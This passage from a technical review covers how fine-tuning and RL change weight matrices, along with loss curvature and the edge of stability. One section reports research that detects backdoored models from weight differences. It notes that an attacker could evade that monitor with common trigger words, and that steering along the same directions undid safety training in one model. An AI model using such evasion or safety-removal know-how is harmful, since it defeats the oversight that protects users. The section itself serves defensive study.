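Miyashita compared the token clusters for the leading singular vectors of unembedding matrices before and after instruction training. The clusters stayed the same in Gemma-2-2B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B several clusters of brackets and punctuation became clusters of words from different languages. Miyashita concluded that training had restructured the Qwen matrix. However, its second to twentieth singular values fall only from 22.9 to 14.3, an average gap of less than 0.5 between neighbouring values, so a modest update could have mixed or reordered the vectors. The SVD of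 the difference between the two Qwen matrices would show how large the update was.

### Intruder dimensions

The best-known result from matching singular vectors concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. It keeps $W_0$ fixed and learns an update of rank $r$:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared it with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They called a singular vector of $W_1$ an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of $W_0$ was below a chosen threshold. In each matrix, they counted the intruders among the ten vectors with the largest singular values.

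LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa, a much smaller model, at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA with rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics. But intruders appeared at every rank when $\alpha$ stayed at 8 instead of increasing with the rank, and higher learning rates produced more of them.

In RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured as the loss on text like the model's original training data. A high learning rate could cause both, so they also tested the effect of intruders directly by multiplying the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$. They then measured the percentage change in task accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

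| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.7$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |

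Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained singular vector instead made forgetting worse. This is a fairly weak control, because shrinking an intruder moves the weights back towards $W_0$, while shrinking a pretrained vector moves them further away. A better control would shrink the whole update by the same total amount.

Intruders also can't be the only cause of forgetting, since full fine-tuning produced almost none but usually caused more forgetting than LoRA after a single task. LoRA caused more forgetting when the learning rate was high or when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, and in both cases it had produced many intruders.

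*VeFA* (2025) argues that a permutation can lower the cosine between corresponding singular vectors without the model forgetting anything, and proposes comparing subspaces instead. Searching over all the old vectors, as Shuttleworth and colleagues do, already allows for a change in their order, but not for mixing among vectors with nearly equal singular values. The choice of subspace also matters, because the left singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so comparing their complete spans would never reveal a new direction.

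A larger study supports the basic finding and suggests why it occurs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, examined 18 LoRA updates to seven base models, and six more that other people had trained. They adapted the threshold for detecting a planted signal in a random matrix, with the pretrained weights in place of the noise. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_i$, an update should create a new leading direction when its largest singular value exceeds

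$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{\varphi(z)}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac1p \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2},$$

where $z$ is slightly above the largest $\sigma_i$. The formula assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to the old singular vectors. For a large random matrix, it gives the same threshold as before.

The formula predicted the measured threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its model's median threshold did about as well, at 83%, but the formula doesn't require measuring any thresholds. It was also good at identifying which layers would contain intruders, with a score of 0.89 where chance is 0.5. At rank 256, 91% of the layers in Mistral 7B contained intruders, while none in OLMo-2 7B did.

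Full fine-tuning spread its updates over roughly 350 to 385 directions. The strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold, which explains why intruders were so rare.

Xie and Alanwar also ran controls closer to the missing one. Strengthening the update only in Mistral layers above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while the same total change in layers below the threshold raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the difference was only about 1.5-fold. Limiting the update in each layer according to its threshold reduced Mistral's forgetting by 62%, but a uniform reduction worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked better. So intruders are a useful sign that a LoRA update is too strong, but there is less evidence that they need separate treatment.

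In the same study, the gaps between the top singular values were too small in all 9,840 layer tests for Wedin's theorem to guarantee that the leading subspace was stable.

### Detecting new behaviour from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the SVD of the weight difference $\Delta W$ to detect behaviours added by fine-tuning. They decomposed $\Delta W$ for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, and kept the top 20 output directions from each. As the model ran, they measured the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each direction, and recorded the highest and lowest values so far. Any text with a value outside the recorded range triggered an alert and extended the range.

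False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If ordinary texts arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$th text sets a new high or low on one direction is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be lower because one unusual text may set new highs or lows on several directions at once.

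The main tests used backdoored models, which ignore their safety training when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Other tests used models trained to "unlearn" a topic, and the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

| Training | What the monitor had to detect | Detected | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types of backdoor | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Backdoor with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
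| Full fine-tuning | Three types of backdoor | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | Backdoor | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning | Harmful requests | 95.4% | 0.90% |
| Unlearning | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute the lower figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats used to set the ranges. Detection was much better with different trigger words. But an attacker could deliberately choose common words, and a trigger that appears while the ranges are being set may go unnoticed later.

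Still, the method did far better than an existing detector, BEAT, on the five models with poisoned feedback. It caught at least 98.7% of triggers in each model, while BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-positive rate of 2%. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor that used just the top few directions could have missed it.

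The method usually needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Decomposing the final weights alone gave perfect detection for some models and nearly random results for others.

The same directions can help auditors who have no particular threat in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts with extreme values on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, two in Llama 3.1 and one in OLMo. In a follow-up test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but the counts didn't predict the difference between the other two. This kind of audit can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

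The directions can also help someone undo safety training. Steering one protected model with them and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and supervised fine-tuning change different parts of a weight matrix. In Qwen3-8B and several other models, reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values and barely rotated the leading singular subspaces. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

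They also looked at "principal weights", the entries with the largest absolute values in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance. They propose that reinforcement learning takes small steps, and that the structure of the pretrained model steers these steps away from the model's most sensitive directions.

The size of the update could explain much of the difference in rotation. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average update norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning. If we make the update in the 2 by 2 example 100 times smaller without changing its direction, the rotation falls from 45 to 0.3 degrees. Zhu and colleagues matched one pair of models on mathematical performance, but not on the size of their updates. Rescaling both updates to the same norm before measuring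 the rotation would make the comparison fairer.

Number formats complicate the result about principal weights. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between adjacent values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.1 the gap is about 0.0005, so adding 0.0001 usually leaves the stored value unchanged. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so the same addition changes the stored value. Large entries, which are more likely to be principal weights, can therefore look unchanged even when training computed updates for them.

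Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this effect but regard it as an amplifier, because the training software keeps its running totals at higher precision. Rounding can still hide many changes, as Shiromani (2026) shows in *What a Weight Update Buys*. Shiromani repeated a published preference-optimisation stage with high-precision weights, then rounded the result to bf16. About 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values, the same proportion as in the published model.

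Zhu and colleagues also rotated or permuted the weights of some layers without changing what the model computed. The entries that training then changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotating a matrix mixes its entries, so the overlap could fall to chance even if training changed the same directions.

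The training experiments are more convincing. Updating only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the course of ordinary reinforcement learning and reached similar accuracy. Updating only the principal weights gave the worst results of the options tested.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, challenge the sharp contrast between the two kinds of training. They wrote each update in terms of the singular vectors of the original matrix, $W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$:

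$$P = U_0^\top \Delta W\, V_0 .$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ change the gains of existing terms, and the off-diagonal entries connect old input directions to different output directions. If the weight matrix isn't square, $P$ may not capture the whole update.

Across 12 training sequences, the diagonal part didn't cleanly separate supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. The singular values before and after every stage had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Cosine similarity doesn't detect a uniform change in scale, and a few large values can dominate it, but this result still counts against the claim that supervised fine-tuning generally distorts the shape of the spectrum.

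Qi and colleagues then removed the diagonal part from 25 updates that had improved mathematical performance. In 24 cases, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often got stuck reconsidering its answers. But the 24 harmless removals are weak evidence about the role of singular values. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the diagonal of a random update holds only 1/4,096 of its squared norm, so removing it would usually have little effect. The study would have been more informative if the researchers had also removed random parts of the same size.

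Shiromani measured how much each update affected a model's predictions compared with random updates of the same size. The ratio was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning and between 388 and 1,508 for reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning follows insensitive directions, although an update can affect predictions far more than a random one and still avoid the most sensitive directions. The ratio also depends on update size, and it fell as supervised updates grew. At equal sizes, the ratios for the published reinforcement learning updates were only 1.2 to 4.5 times higher than those for supervised training of another 7-billion-parameter model.

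Some researchers have found that a single direction in each update provides most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the top term of each update's SVD and rescales it to the norm of the full update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the resulting model's reasoning as virtually equivalent to that of the fully trained one. But if the top term holds 4% of the squared norm, rescaling makes it five times larger, so the result doesn't show that the term is sufficient at its original size. The result is also compatible with the findings on principal weights, because an update's dominant direction can overlap little with the dominant directions of $W_0$.

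### Successive updates in models that suddenly generalise

Decomposing a series of weight updates can show the directions in which training is moving the weights. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) applied this to two-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. Some of these models first memorise their training examples and only later begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Xu wrote each of the last 20 updates to the attention weights as a row of 131,072 numbers and took the SVD of the resulting matrix. Its right singular vectors are directions in the space of all the attention weights.

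The gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between updates shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked. It shrank by a comparable factor in only one of 24 other runs. But the gap also shrinks whenever the updates get smaller, so part of the drop may be due to training converging.

The leading directions didn't correspond to any component that Xu examined. The largest share of a direction in any one head was about 0.14, compared with 0.125 if it were spread evenly over the eight heads. Changing the weights along a direction altered about 40 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions, measured by effective rank. The directions overlapped in their effects on sparse autoencoder features, but no more than random directions did.

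Structure appeared when Xu looked at which inputs the change affected. For a direction $v_k$ and a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$, Xu computed

$$f_k(a,b) = \|h(a,b;\theta + \varepsilon v_k) - h(a,b;\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $h$ is the residual stream and $\varepsilon$ is a small step. For addition, Xu averaged $f_k$ over all pairs with the same sum and split the result into waves. The strongest wave had a frequency of 25 or 26 for each of the three leading directions, and held between 16% and 40% of the power.

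Multiplication showed a similar pattern after a change of variables. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and $5^s \times 5^t = 5^{s+t}$, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. When Xu grouped the pairs by the sum of their exponents, the strongest wave's share of the power for the first direction rose from 5% to 32%, and all three leading directions had the same frequency.

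Xu compares these shares with 2.1%, the share each frequency would have if all were equally strong. That baseline is too low, because the strongest of 48 frequencies in pure noise would hold about 9% on average. The highest values for addition and multiplication are still well above chance. But for $x^2 + y^2$, the peaks were only about 10 to 15% in every set of waves that Xu tried. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the lesser ones. Even for addition, the fourth direction had a higher share than the second (18% compared with 16%).

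Including the products of features from addition and multiplication raised the share of variance explained in the effects for $x^2 + y^2$ from 4% to 16%. When one model learned all three tasks together, the directions for $x^2 + y^2$ also took on the frequency used for addition, which suggests that the model reused part of that computation. In all these cases, the rules of arithmetic indicated which functions to test. Xu points out that nobody knows the equivalent functions for language, so researchers would have to discover them before interpreting a language model's updates this way.

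## Measuring loss curvature to diagnose training

A weight update that is too large can raise the loss, even if its direction is good. The size at which this happens depends on the curvature of the loss, which the eigenvalues of the Hessian describe. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness. Comparing the sharpness with the learning rate, which scales every update, helps show how close training is to becoming unstable.

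### The stability threshold

Near a minimum, moving a distance $e$ along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\frac12\lambda e^2$, so the slope there is $\lambda e$. Gradient descent subtracts the slope multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta\lambda e_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_t .$$

For a positive eigenvalue, the error shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ is above $-1$, so $\lambda$ must be below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. If $\lambda = 150$, the factor is $-0.5$, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. If $\lambda = 210$, the factor is $-1.1$, so each step lands on the other side of the minimum and 10% further away. After 50 steps, the error is 117 times as large.

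The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the error along each one evolves separately. At the same learning rate, the error along a direction with $\lambda = 1$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall tenfold. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but the sharpest direction becomes unstable if the rate is too high, which limits the rate for every direction.

Momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step, raises the threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give it as $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for the usual form of momentum, or $3.8/\eta$ when the momentum setting $\beta$ is 0.9. The Adam optimizer averages past gradients instead of adding them up, which makes its threshold ten times higher at that setting. As Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient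 Methods at the Edge of Stability*, explain, the general formula is

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

which is $38/\eta$ for $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $78/\eta$ for $\beta_1 = 0.95$.

Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the threshold applies to the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, $P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}$. Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and $P$ has entries 10 and 0.01. The preconditioned eigenvalues are 10 and 100, so the second direction is the flatter one for gradient descent but the sharper one for Adam. Comparing the raw sharpness with $38/\eta$, or the preconditioned sharpness with $2/\eta$, is therefore a mistake.

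Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes the threshold very little. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, show that decay of strength $\gamma$ lowers it to $2/\eta - \gamma$ for gradient descent and to

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

for Adam. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam's threshold falls from 38,000 to 37,998.

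### Finding the top eigenvalue

The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights has $10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store. But we can find its top eigenvalue using only products of the Hessian with a vector. If $g$ is the gradient and $v$ is a fixed vector, then

$$Hv = \nabla (g \cdot v),$$

so software can get the product by differentiating the single number $g \cdot v$. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, estimate that this takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

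Power iteration multiplies a starting vector by $H$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each product enlarges the component along the top eigenvector relative to the others. For the 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, starting from $(1,0)$, the successive estimates $v^\top H v$ of the top eigenvalue are 2, 2.8, 2.976 and 2.997, and the true value is 3. The first step shrinks the error fivefold, and later steps shrink it by a factor approaching nine, the square of the ratio between the eigenvalues 3 and 1. If the second eigenvalue were 95% of the first, reducing the error tenfold would take about 22 products even at the limiting rate. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which could be negative.

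The Lanczos method uses the same products more efficiently. It keeps the whole sequence $v, Hv, H^2v, \dots$, restricts $H$ to the space these vectors span, and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting small matrix. These approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $H$. In the 2 by 2 example, $v$ and $Hv$ already span the plane, so the method gives 3 and 1 exactly. For a large model, the method needs a lot of memory because each stored vector has as many entries as the model has weights.

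*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam et al., 2026) tracks sharpness throughout training by starting power iteration at each training step from the eigenvector found at the previous one. The paper reports that this takes fewer than five matrix-vector products per step, even in transformers with billions of parameters. The method's guarantee requires a gap between the top two eigenvalues, as the Davis–Kahan theorem does.

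That gap may not exist. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a one-block transformer with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for each step. Two to six eigenvalues were above $2/\eta$ at once, and the top eigenvectors at successive steps were nearly perpendicular. Power iteration that started from the previous step's vector gave too low a value for the top eigenvalue. Such estimates are therefore worth checking occasionally with a fresh Lanczos run.

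### A cheaper measure along the update

Many fast implementations of attention don't support second derivatives, so Kalra and colleagues avoid them. They take the update direction $d$ that the optimizer has computed and look for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which a step along it would raise the loss. Doubling or halving an initial guess gives a range that contains $\eta_c$, and repeatedly halving the range narrows it. If the search starts from the previous value of $\eta_c$, it needs only five or six forward passes. They call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness.

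If the loss is approximately quadratic, the step raises it when $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$, where

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{d^\top H d}{d \cdot g}.$$

For gradient descent, $d = g$. If $c_i$ is the gradient's component along the $i$th eigenvector, the formula becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it equals the largest only if the gradient lies entirely in the top eigenspace.

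The difference can be large. Suppose the eigenvalues are 200 and 10, and the gradient has components 1 and 3 along their eigenvectors. The average is $(200 + 90)/10 = 29$, so the line search gives a critical learning rate of about 0.07, although training is stable only below 0.01. If the loss is exactly quadratic with a minimum of zero, a step with $\eta = 0.05$ lowers the loss from 0.45 to 0.32, but the next step raises it to 16.4. The line search doesn't detect this increase because it tests only one step.

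Kalra and colleagues saw this difference in a small image network trained with full-batch gradient descent. The top eigenvalue rose gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the threshold. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In a language model with about 100 million parameters, the critical sharpness closely followed the preconditioned sharpness but stayed below Adam's threshold. The upper bound is only approximate for Adam, because momentum changes the update direction.

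### The edge of stability

In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small photographs, using full-batch gradient descent. With a learning rate of 1/300, the sharpness rose for almost all of training but never reached the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the formula predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step while falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability.

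Another run showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. When the learning rate was cut from 0.01 to 0.0067 partway through, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. The sharpness could be kept below the threshold throughout training with a small enough learning rate, but training was then slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate.

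A quadratic loss can't explain the recovery, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Farid illustrates the effect of varying curvature with a two-weight loss, $\frac12(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. Its minima form a valley along the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, and the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With a learning rate of 0.95, the threshold is 2.11. When training starts near $(1.6, 0.4)$, where the curvature is 2.74, the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps. The oscillation also moves the weights along the valley to a flatter part, where they settle at a curvature of 2.01.

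Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, build on a general version of this explanation by Damian and colleagues. Let $x$ be the displacement along the top eigenvector and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12 \beta x_t^2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ now measures how strongly the oscillation reduces the sharpness. When $y$ is positive, the oscillation grows until $\frac12\beta x^2$ exceeds $\alpha$, and the sharpness starts to fall.

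Training on random batches adds noise to $x$, which keeps the oscillation going even when the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. Liao and colleagues calculate that the sharpness settles below the threshold by about

$$\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. Halving the batch size roughly doubles $\sigma^2$, and therefore the gap. So a sharpness below $2/\eta$ in ordinary training doesn't show that a larger learning rate would be stable.

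The derivation assumes one dominant eigenvalue, which Farid's transformer did not have. Its top eigenvalue was 5 to 14% above the $2/\eta$ threshold even without batch noise, while the curvature along the actual steps averaged within 0.2% of it. A top eigenvalue slightly above the threshold is therefore not evidence that training is about to diverge.

Adam behaves differently. In their 2022 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness of several image networks levelled off at $38/\eta$, but the raw sharpness usually kept rising. Adam can move into more sharply curved regions because $P$ adapts to the gradients there. When they froze $P$ at a value from the middle of training, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising.

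### The bulk, the outliers and negative curvature

Most Hessian spectra have a few large positive outliers and a bulk of eigenvalues close to zero. The outliers limit the learning rate, and the weights can move along the bulk's eigenvectors with little effect on the loss.

Much of the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues can result from a network having more weights than outputs to fit. The two-layer network in the 2021 experiments had roughly 650,000 weights and produced ten outputs for each of 5,000 images. If such a network fits every output exactly under squared error, a small change in the weights affects the loss only through those 50,000 outputs. At least 600,000 eigenvalues, over 90% of the total, must then be zero. Approximations that factor the curvature layer by layer let researchers examine more of the spectrum, which they use to separate memorised from general computation.

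Some eigenvalues are usually negative, so the loss curves downward along their eigenvectors. For $\lambda = -20$, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is 1.2 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1.02 at 0.001. It exceeds 1 at every learning rate, so a quadratic model of the loss always predicts runaway movement. Training can stay stable because the real loss doesn't keep curving downward forever. Negative curvature shows that the weights are not at a minimum, but it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

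The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate from one batch. Suppose two batches have diagonal Hessians with entries $(5,-3)$ and $(-3,5)$. Lanczos finds a smallest eigenvalue of $-3$ in each, although both eigenvalues of the average Hessian are 1. Each batch also overestimates the largest eigenvalue, but Cai and colleagues found the problem much worse for the smallest eigenvalues. Across ten batches from a real model, the top eigenvectors agreed closely while the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular. They therefore used a new batch for each Hessian-vector product in their power iteration to average out the differences between batches.

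### Evidence from language models

The largest model with published measurements of this kind seems to be the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Kalra and colleagues found that its critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a later stage on more specialised data. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, so the threshold was rising too. The measurements are good evidence of progressive sharpening, but they don't show that the model was at the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training and had to rebuild Adam's running averages because the originals weren't available.

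Cai and colleagues tested for the edge directly, using over 3,000 checkpoints from models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and added enough curvature to cancel the estimated negative eigenvalues. They then simulated training at a range of learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was within 10% of the one in use. Unlike a comparison with $38/\eta$, this test accounts for batch noise.

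| Training condition | Checkpoints at the edge |
|---|---|
| Three lowest peak learning rates, models with 104 to 787 million parameters | 17 to 19 of 30 for each size |
| Peak learning rates of 0.01 and above, same models | 12 of 90 |
| 43-million-parameter model, batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences | Most of training |
| Same small model, batches of 256 | Only the first few |
| Same small model, learning rate cut from 0.008 to 70% of its value | 26 of 36 after the cut |
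| Same small model, learning rate cut from 0.002 to 60% or less | None after the cut |

The edge of stability is common in language model training, but it can disappear when batches are small or the learning rate falls far enough. Very high learning rates can push training past the edge. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the highest stable rate in the simulations averaged about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

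Negative curvature was more persistent. Cai and colleagues say they always observed it, but at the three lowest peak learning rates, only 26 or 27 of the 30 checkpoints for each model size met their criterion. The criterion requires a negative eigenvalue with a magnitude no more than a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue, so a checkpoint that failed may have had too much negative curvature rather than none.

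Rare tokens can distort all of these measurements. A rare token's embedding has a tiny entry in $P$, so the token can dominate the preconditioned Hessian if it appears in the batch used for the measurement. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removed texts containing the rarest ones. With a larger vocabulary, it is sensible to check whether a high value persists across several batches.

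### Interpreting changes in curvature

Steadily rising sharpness is normal when training is below the threshold or the learning rate is falling, and isn't evidence of overfitting. If the sharpness oscillates around a constant level, the learning rate is probably limiting it. The best check is to copy the run and lower the learning rate slightly in the copy. If the sharpness then climbs to a new level, the learning rate was holding it down. In that case, small short-term rises in the loss are expected and need no action.

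A sudden surge in curvature that coincides with a loss spike is more worrying. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the two coincide in large transformers, and that preconditioned curvature increases with depth. They propose keeping some layers inactive while the learning rate rises at the start of training. Such a surge could be either the cause or the result of the spike, and measurements from the steps just before can help show which. Recording the raw and preconditioned values separately also helps, because halving every entry of $P$ doubles the preconditioned sharpness even if the loss surface hasn't changed.

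A fall in sharpness near the end of training can also be harmless. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness often drops once the model is confident about its training examples, because the loss curves less when predictions are confident.

High curvature at the end of pretraining may make later fine-tuning more damaging. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models. At the same fine-tuning loss, models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate lost more of their general abilities. They argue that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss, which makes this forgetting worse. Part of their evidence comes from a toy regression network, where forgetting was greater in runs that spent more time in sharp regions.

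Kalra and colleagues adapted the line search to help choose fine-tuning data. They measured how far they could move OLMo-2 7B's weights along an update computed from one data mixture before the loss on another task rose. These distances were about equal across tasks when the mixture was 70% ordinary pretraining text and 30% mathematics. In actual training runs, about 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge. The rough agreement is encouraging because the measurement doesn't require a training run for every mixture, but the test covered only one model and one pair of data sources.

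### Flat minima and generalisation

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better. If the minimum for new data is slightly displaced from the one for the training data, the loss on the new data rises less when the minimum is flat. A displacement of 0.1 along an eigenvector raises the loss by 1 if the eigenvalue is 200, but by only 0.01 if it is 2.

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the same function can have very different sharpness depending on which weights represent it. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the two-weight example, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same product, but the sharpness is 2 at the first minimum and about 100 at the second. Since the predictions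 on new data are also the same, sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

One response is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights, as Kwon and colleagues (2021) do in *ASAM*. In the example, multiplying row $i$ and column $i$ of the Hessian by $|w_i|$ for each $i$ makes the largest eigenvalue 2 at every minimum. This corrects for rescaling, but not for every change of coordinates.

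Another reply is that training can settle at some equivalent sets of weights but not others. With a learning rate of 0.95, for example, gradient descent can settle stably near $(1,1)$ but not near $(10, 0.1)$. Sharpness might therefore still predict generalisation among the networks that training produces, even though it can't do so for all possible networks.

The evidence that flatter solutions generalise better is mixed. Kalra and colleagues cite work by Kaur and others in which flatter solutions generalised better in some settings and worse in others. Rofin and colleagues cite two studies of fine-tuned language models in which sharper models did worse on data both like and unlike the fine-tuning data. But Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found that even rescaled measures of sharpness tracked settings such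 as the learning rate better than generalisation. In several of their comparisons, sharper models did better on data unlike the training data.

The edge of stability makes these correlations especially hard to interpret. Full-batch runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 tend to end with sharpness near 200 and 100. If the run with the higher rate generalises better, its flatness could be the reason, but so could any other effect of that rate. A better test would change the sharpness directly, for example with a penalty, while keeping the learning rate fixed.

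## Separating memorised from general computation by curvature

Curvature can also help interpret a trained network's weights. If a small change along some direction in the weights alters the predictions for many inputs, much of the model's computation depends on that direction. Researchers have used this idea to look for the weights a model uses to recite memorised text. The search requires the whole curvature spectrum, including the small eigenvalues that power iteration and the Lanczos method don't reach in a large model.

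### Factoring a layer's curvature

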